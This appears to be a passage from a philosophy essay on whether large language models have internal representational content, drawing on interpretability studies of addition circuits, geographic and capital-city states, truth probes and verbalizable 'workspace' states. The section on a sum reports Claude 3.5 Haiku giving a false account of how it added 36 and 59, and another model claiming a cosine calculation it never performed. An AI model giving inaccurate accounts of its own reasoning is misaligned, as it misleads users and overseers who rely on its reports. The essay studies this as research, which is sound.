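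Even a mapping that works for new examples may pick out states that have little effect on a model's output. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained mappings from the states of one language model to those of another and tested them on 20 new questions. In three pairs of models, the mapped state was closest to the second model's state for the same question 45 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. He then put the mapped states into the second model while it was generating text. In one pair, the text was closest to the model's states for the right question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when he inserted a state from the wrong question. The other two pairs showed no effect, although their states had matched just as well.

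The samples are small, and the method of inserting the states might have caused the failures. Still, the study shows that a close match between states can leave open how the models use them. Cárdenas Piepereit claims only to have transferred a vehicle in the successful pair, not its meaning. Liberals could accept the successful case as a reason to investigate further, but they would want to know what the state does in each model and what training selected it for.

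Geiger and colleagues raise a last difficulty about error. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two things are the same, except that it treats a star and a comet as matching. If we match the network to an algorithm that simply tests for sameness, its inner state misrepresents that pair as the same. But an algorithm with an exception for a star and a comet would match the network perfectly. The state would then mean "the same, or a star and a comet", and it would never be wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, and perfect access to the network does not solve it.

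They suggest that we might prefer the simple algorithm because it is more useful for prediction, or because the larger system treats the odd answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. Egan would welcome the first reason, since it makes the error depend partly on what we want from the explanation. Teleosemantic theories require the second reason. If training rewarded the network for answering correctly and merely failed to remove its response to the star and the comet, that response is an error whichever algorithm we find more convenient. To establish this, researchers would have to examine how the network acquired the state as well as what the state does now.

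## Whether language models have internal content or only meaningful text

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Unlike the network that predicts Othello moves, it produces sentences that can be true or false. Its output "Elms lose their leaves in autumn" is about elms because English speakers use the word "elm" for elms. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about people in 1975. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell them apart.

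The sentence therefore has public meaning, just as the calculator's display does, whether or not anything inside the machine is about trees. Fluent text can still lead people to perceive a mind behind it, a tendency that Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call "linguistic pareidolia" in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They allow that some psychological descriptions of language models may be correct, but the text alone is weak evidence for them. Better evidence has to come from the states that produce the text.

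### A sum and its explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. When researchers asked it to add 36 and 59, it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model and found a different process. They built a more readable approximation of the network from units called features, and labelled each feature by the kind of text that activates it. They then traced how the features influence one another and tested the resulting hypotheses by changing states in the original model.

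The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other computed the sum's last digit, which is 5 when the numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining the two gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This works as long as the estimate is within 5 of the right answer. An estimate of 88 would have given 85.

Neither path contains anything like the calculator's carry switch. The explanation is a good description of how people add 36 and 59, but it is false of what the network had just done. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations but had to learn to do them without such instructions, so it developed its own method.

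The explanation may never have been a report on the process, since whatever produced it may have had no access to the two paths. But false explanations do not show that a system lacks internal content. In experiments on choice blindness, people who were secretly handed a photograph they had not chosen often explained why they had chosen it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare the model's mistake with such cases. A model's written steps are also sometimes accurate. When a Claude model worked out the square root of 0.64, its states included one for the square root of 64, which matched its written reasoning. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one.

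The clearest evidence of what the states in the two paths represent concerns the feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It is active in many texts that do not look like sums. In one, a list of references cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The last digit of the sum would have been 8 if both numbers had ended in 9, so the changed state explains which mistake the model made. On Shea's account, this is a good reason to say that the state represents the last digits of the numbers being added.

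We have less reason to say that the model represents a rule of addition. The step from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5" is direct, like the step from rain to wet streets, and no other part of the network has to use a statement of the rule.

The evidence is also limited, because the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The internal states that carry content can also be described in other ways. For example, IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI, summarises work on models that store numbers along a helix. The helix has one cycle that repeats every 10 numbers, for the last digit, and another that repeats every 2, for odd and even. Moving a state to another number's place on the helix changed the output.

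### Maps of colours and capitals

The state for "ends in 5" might be about numbers or only about written numerals, and the same doubt applies to every state of a model trained only on text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. When an islander writes about coconuts, the message refers to the fruit, but the octopus has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal with one. Bender and Koller argued that text-only models are in the same position.

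One answer is that a model's internal states may represent the world by sharing its structure, just as a map can represent streets that have never caused any of its lines to move. Early studies found many such correspondences. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the patterns that colour words produce in three models with a standard chart of how colours look, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found directions in other models' activity that varied with the dates of events and the locations of places.

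Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a structural correspondence between a network's internal states and the world is not enough for those states to represent the world. The network also has to use the correspondence. Otherwise its state for a colour word would not represent the colour, just as a brick does not represent Everest merely because the two correspond structurally in some way.

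Some language models seem to use relations among their states. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied questions about capital cities. As a simplified example, suppose the state for France is (3, 1), the state for Paris is (3, 5) and the state for Poland is (7, 2). The step from France to Paris is (0, 4), and the same step from Poland leads to (7, 6), which would be the state for Warsaw. The researchers extracted such a vector from the network while it answered "Warsaw" and added it to the states for other countries. This turned China into Beijing and Somalia into Mogadishu. It had no effect in 37 percent of cases, and often it made the right city more likely without making it the answer.

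We cannot tell from these results whether the structure mirrors capitals or sentences about capitals. People use "navy" and "turquoise" in similar sentences because the colours are similar, so the pattern of words mirrors the pattern of colours. A network that had learned only the pattern of words would therefore also match the pattern of colours. This seems to be the best objection to the appeal to structure.

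In ordinary text, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Williams proposes adjusting a network's states to match the real capitals more closely and, in a separate trial, to match more closely how often the words occur together. If the first change improved the network's performance more, that would be evidence that the network relies on a match with the world.

Yida Chen and colleagues have run part of this test. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two models, then pushed the internal state for a city away from its true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. But the researchers did not try the rival change, so their experiment cannot rule out that the internal states match patterns of words instead.

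Even the full test might not rule out the possibility that the network represents only patterns in text. After "the capital of Australia is", most texts continue with "Canberra". A network that had learned how such sentences continue, and not just which words occur together, would also benefit from a state closer to the real capital. The more closely a pattern of words matches the facts, the harder it is to find a case where the two differ.

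Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by comparing models. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the states of large models become more alike as the models improve because they are all approaching the structure of one reality. The researchers measure this likeness by comparing which inputs produce similar states in each model. For example, two models agree about a dog, a wolf and a bus if, in both models, the states for the dog and the wolf are close together and far from the state for the bus.

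Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that this agreement does not solve the disjunction problem, because two models could share a state whether it represents only dogs or both dogs and badly lit horses. They also cite a 2026 study by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, which showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported agreements disappeared and only more local ones remained.

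### What training selects for

A teleosemanticist would ask what the states are for. Williams follows Shea and looks at how the model acquired its dispositions. Most models acquire them in two stages. In pre-training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts its connections to make the actual continuation more likely. Later, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the second network's scores become the reward for further training.

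Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków tomorrow and hardly anyone hears about it. A model asked for the capital of Poland still answers "Warsaw". That answer is a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but it is correct if the task is to continue text as people would, because people are still writing "Warsaw". Williams thinks that pre-training alone gives a model only the task of continuing text, since it would penalise a continuation for being unlikely but never for being false. Human feedback can add the task of answering truly, because evaluators often reject answers for being false.

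A model with only pre-training may still have states about Poland. To predict what someone who knows little geography would write, a network might first work out the real capital and then change the answer. The function of the whole system would be to predict words, but one of its intermediate states would have the function of matching the facts. Williams thinks a network might work this way, or might go directly from some words to others.

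One weakness of the appeal to human feedback is that evaluators can reward only what seems true to them. They reward a false answer that convinces them as they would a true one, so perhaps training selects for answers that people find convincing. The magnetic bacterium raised the same problem. Millikan would presumably say that the relevant condition is the one that explains why the answers were worth having, which is more often that they were true than that they were convincing. But evaluators may also like an answer because it is polite or flatters them. The case for truth is stronger when a program checks the answer, as it can for a sum, because a wrong answer then loses the reward however convincing it is.

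### From words to things

Another proposal is that words connect a model to the world. People write "coconut" partly because there are coconuts, and a state in the model responds to the word, so that state carries some information about coconuts.

The state may carry very little information about the coconut itself. Suppose the state matches the word 90 percent of the time, and the word matches the presence of a coconut near the writer 60 percent of the time. If the mismatches are independent and evenly spread, the state matches the presence of the coconut in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 percent of cases. It then carries about 0.02 bits of mutual information about the coconut, compared with 0.53 bits about the word. Williams raises the general difficulty that people constantly write about things that are absent, past, imaginary or false.

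A liberal about representation need not abandon that view here, since a beaver's tail slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms. But when diving in response to a slap succeeds, it succeeds because of the danger, whereas nothing the octopus does with "coconut" succeeds because of a coconut. The causal proposal therefore seems incomplete without an appeal to function.

Another account of reference does not depend on correlation. Someone who has never met Aristotle can refer to him because the name has passed from speaker to speaker since his lifetime. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a model's words might refer in a similar way, because they come from people who used them to refer. This argument supports the view that the output has public meaning, but it is harder to extend to internal states. On Saul Kripke's account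 of names, each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Such an intention already has content, so it cannot explain how the model's states first got theirs.

The argument about text alone also applies to fewer systems than it used to. Many recent models take images as well as words, and some operate software or robots. Their internal states can respond to a photograph of a coconut, and an experimenter can show the models a different fruit. For these models, the question of content is much more like the question about monkeys and mice.

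### When a state is a belief

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found features for Texas, although the word "Texas" does not appear in the prompt. When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the answer depends at least partly on an intermediate step, alongside a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

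*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes four standards for judging whether a model's internal state is a belief, such as the belief that Dallas is in Texas. The state should be accurate, at least on matters where we would expect the model to be well informed. It should be coherent, so that the model does not treat a sentence and its negation as both true. It should be uniform, so that truth is encoded the same way across all subjects, including geography and medicine. And the model should use the state to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein allow a state to meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, as people's beliefs do.

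The standards grew out of problems with truth probes, which are meant to detect from a network's internal states whether it takes a sentence to be true. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann found that some probes trained on sentences labelled true or false could do badly on negated sentences. If a probe scores "Paris is in France" at 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" at 0.8, it is probably detecting something that correlates with true sentences in its training set, such as a familiar pair of names.

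Collin Burns and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that one could train a probe without labels, by requiring its scores to be coherent. If p is its score for a sentence and q its score for the negation, their method makes this quantity as small as possible:

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first part penalises scores that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But a probe for "most people believe this" would also give a high score to one sentence and a low score to the other in many pairs. Coherent scores therefore don't show whether a probe has found what the model takes to be true or what the model has learned about people's beliefs.

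Researchers could use popular errors to help distinguish a model's own beliefs from its beliefs about other people. They would change the model's internal state for such an error. If the model then stopped relying on the error in its own calculations, the state would look more like the model's belief. If the change affected only its predictions of what others would write, the state would look more like a belief about them.

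In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that we should try to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. The main challenge, which he calls "thought logging", is to record all of a system's relevant attitudes as they change. To log a belief, a method would have to show how the parts combine into a proposition and what attitude the system has to it. A list of active features that included "Dallas" and "Texas" would not be enough, because the same two features could be active when a model is working out that Dallas is in Texas, doubting it, or continuing a story in which it is false.

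Chalmers also considers philosophical theories of what gives a system attitudes such as beliefs, and these theories could guide the search for such attitudes. Some start with the causes and uses of internal states, and others with the interpretation that makes best sense of the whole system. Neither kind would let us identify a belief from a single feature alone.

### States that a model can put into words

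Haiku's account of its addition raises the question of whether a model's words ever depend on its inner states in the way a report should. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a set of states for which they do. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for directions of activity that tend to make a model produce a given word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

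J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the activity in that layer and h(final) is the activity in the last one, from which the model computes a score for every word. J therefore measures how a small change in the layer affects the end of the process. They average over a thousand texts because they want a general readiness to produce the word. A direction that adds 2 to the score of "rugby" in every text has an average effect of 2. One that does so in a single text has an average effect of 0.002.

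In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model than Haiku, to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

They then divided the model's whole pattern of activity for a concept into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part made up only 6 or 7 percent of the variation. But when they swapped this part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest at the same strength. The 5 percent fell to zero when they prevented the change from reaching the readable part at later stages.

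These states also hold information that the model is not about to write. As the model copied a sentence about a crooked painting, with instructions to work out 3² − 2 at the same time, the lens showed "nine" in one layer and "seven" in a later one. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on a model not made by Anthropic.

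The lens labels a state by the word the state promotes, so the label does not settle what the state represents. The soccer state might be about soccer, about the word "soccer", or a command to produce the word when someone asks. An experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe counts against the last reading. After a model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its state for Spanish with the one for French. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language of the passage, "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello", and "Franc" when asked for the currency before the euro. A command to produce the word "French" would not have changed the other two answers. But "French" and "franc" also go together in text, so this does not answer the objection about patterns of words.

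When the same altered model continued the passage, it went on writing in Spanish, so other states must have kept track of the language without being available for the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar with grammar. A model predicted an adjective where the sentence needed one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when someone had asked for the part of speech. At least for a liberal, who cares about whether the system uses a state, the state can therefore have content even if the model can't put it into words. In the Spanish case, the model's answers fitted one language and its writing another, so it is hard to say what the model believed about the passage, and it seems to fail the standard of uniformity.

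The findings also do not show that models can explain their own processes. A model can have "nine" available for an answer without having access to how it got from 3² to nine. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the readable states leave out much of what the model does, as people's awareness leaves out much of what their brains do, but they think researchers have not yet documented this well enough.

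The word "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and do not claim that it has the full architecture the theory describes. In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and his co-authors think there is strong evidence for a privileged set of representations, but are less sure that these form a single stream, let alone a workspace that serves separate modules. Someone who thinks content requires consciousness will therefore find little here to settle whether the model has internal content.

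### Texas on the competing accounts

The views from earlier sections lead to different conclusions about Haiku's Texas state, even if everyone accepts the experiment.

On Shea's theory, the internal state is a strong candidate for having content. Training stabilised correct answers across many kinds of question, later layers use the information the internal state carries, and changing it produces the answer that would be right for another state. Shea would still need to know what training selected for to say whether it represents the place or a pattern in what people write about the place. Neander's theory, if it applied here at all, would probably imply that it represents the words, because a text-only system has only ever responded to words.

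Ramsey would classify the Texas state, taken by itself, as a receptor, because "Dallas" activates it and it helps to produce "Austin". He should find a stronger case for representation in the step that maps many countries to their capitals, because that step depends partly on relations among the model's internal states. The Texas state also occurs when nothing in the prompt mentions Texas, whereas the rod on the toy car cannot operate in the absence of what it responds to.

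Burge's account of perceptual constancies does not apply to a system that perceives nothing, but we can still apply his more general test, which is whether an explanation requires the state to have content. Causes alone explain why the model answered "Sacramento" after the exchange. Explaining how it gets so many capitals right requires mentioning accuracy, but this could be the accuracy of its sentences, which nobody disputes. A conservative can therefore grant that the text has content and wait for an explanation that requires the state to have content too.

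Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, gives a conservative reason to doubt that language models have internal content. Wu distinguishes states that compress patterns in data from states that a system uses because of what they are about, and thinks that language models have not clearly got beyond the first kind. States of the second kind can be wrong by the system's own standards, not only by an observer's. The experiment that exchanged Texas for California does not meet this condition, because nothing in it shows the model treating "Sacramento" as a mistake. But a frog that snaps at a pellet may not treat that as a mistake either, so a liberal will think Wu's condition requires more than representation.

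Egan can describe the whole experiment without deciding whether the model represents the state of Texas or the word "Texas". Her theory proper would include the calculations on the vectors and the fact that certain vectors correspond to certain words and places. "The model represents Texas" would be a gloss that helps readers follow the steps. She would still need the researchers' interventions, because they show that there is a vehicle to gloss.

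Dennett's view does not require interventions, which is a disadvantage here. If we predict what Haiku will write by treating it as a rational agent, we should probably ascribe to it the belief that it carried the 1, because doing so lets us predict its answers to further questions about the sum. But this belief does not let us predict which errors Haiku will make when the rough path's result is too low. We need to consider the two paths to predict those errors, whatever we decide the paths represent.
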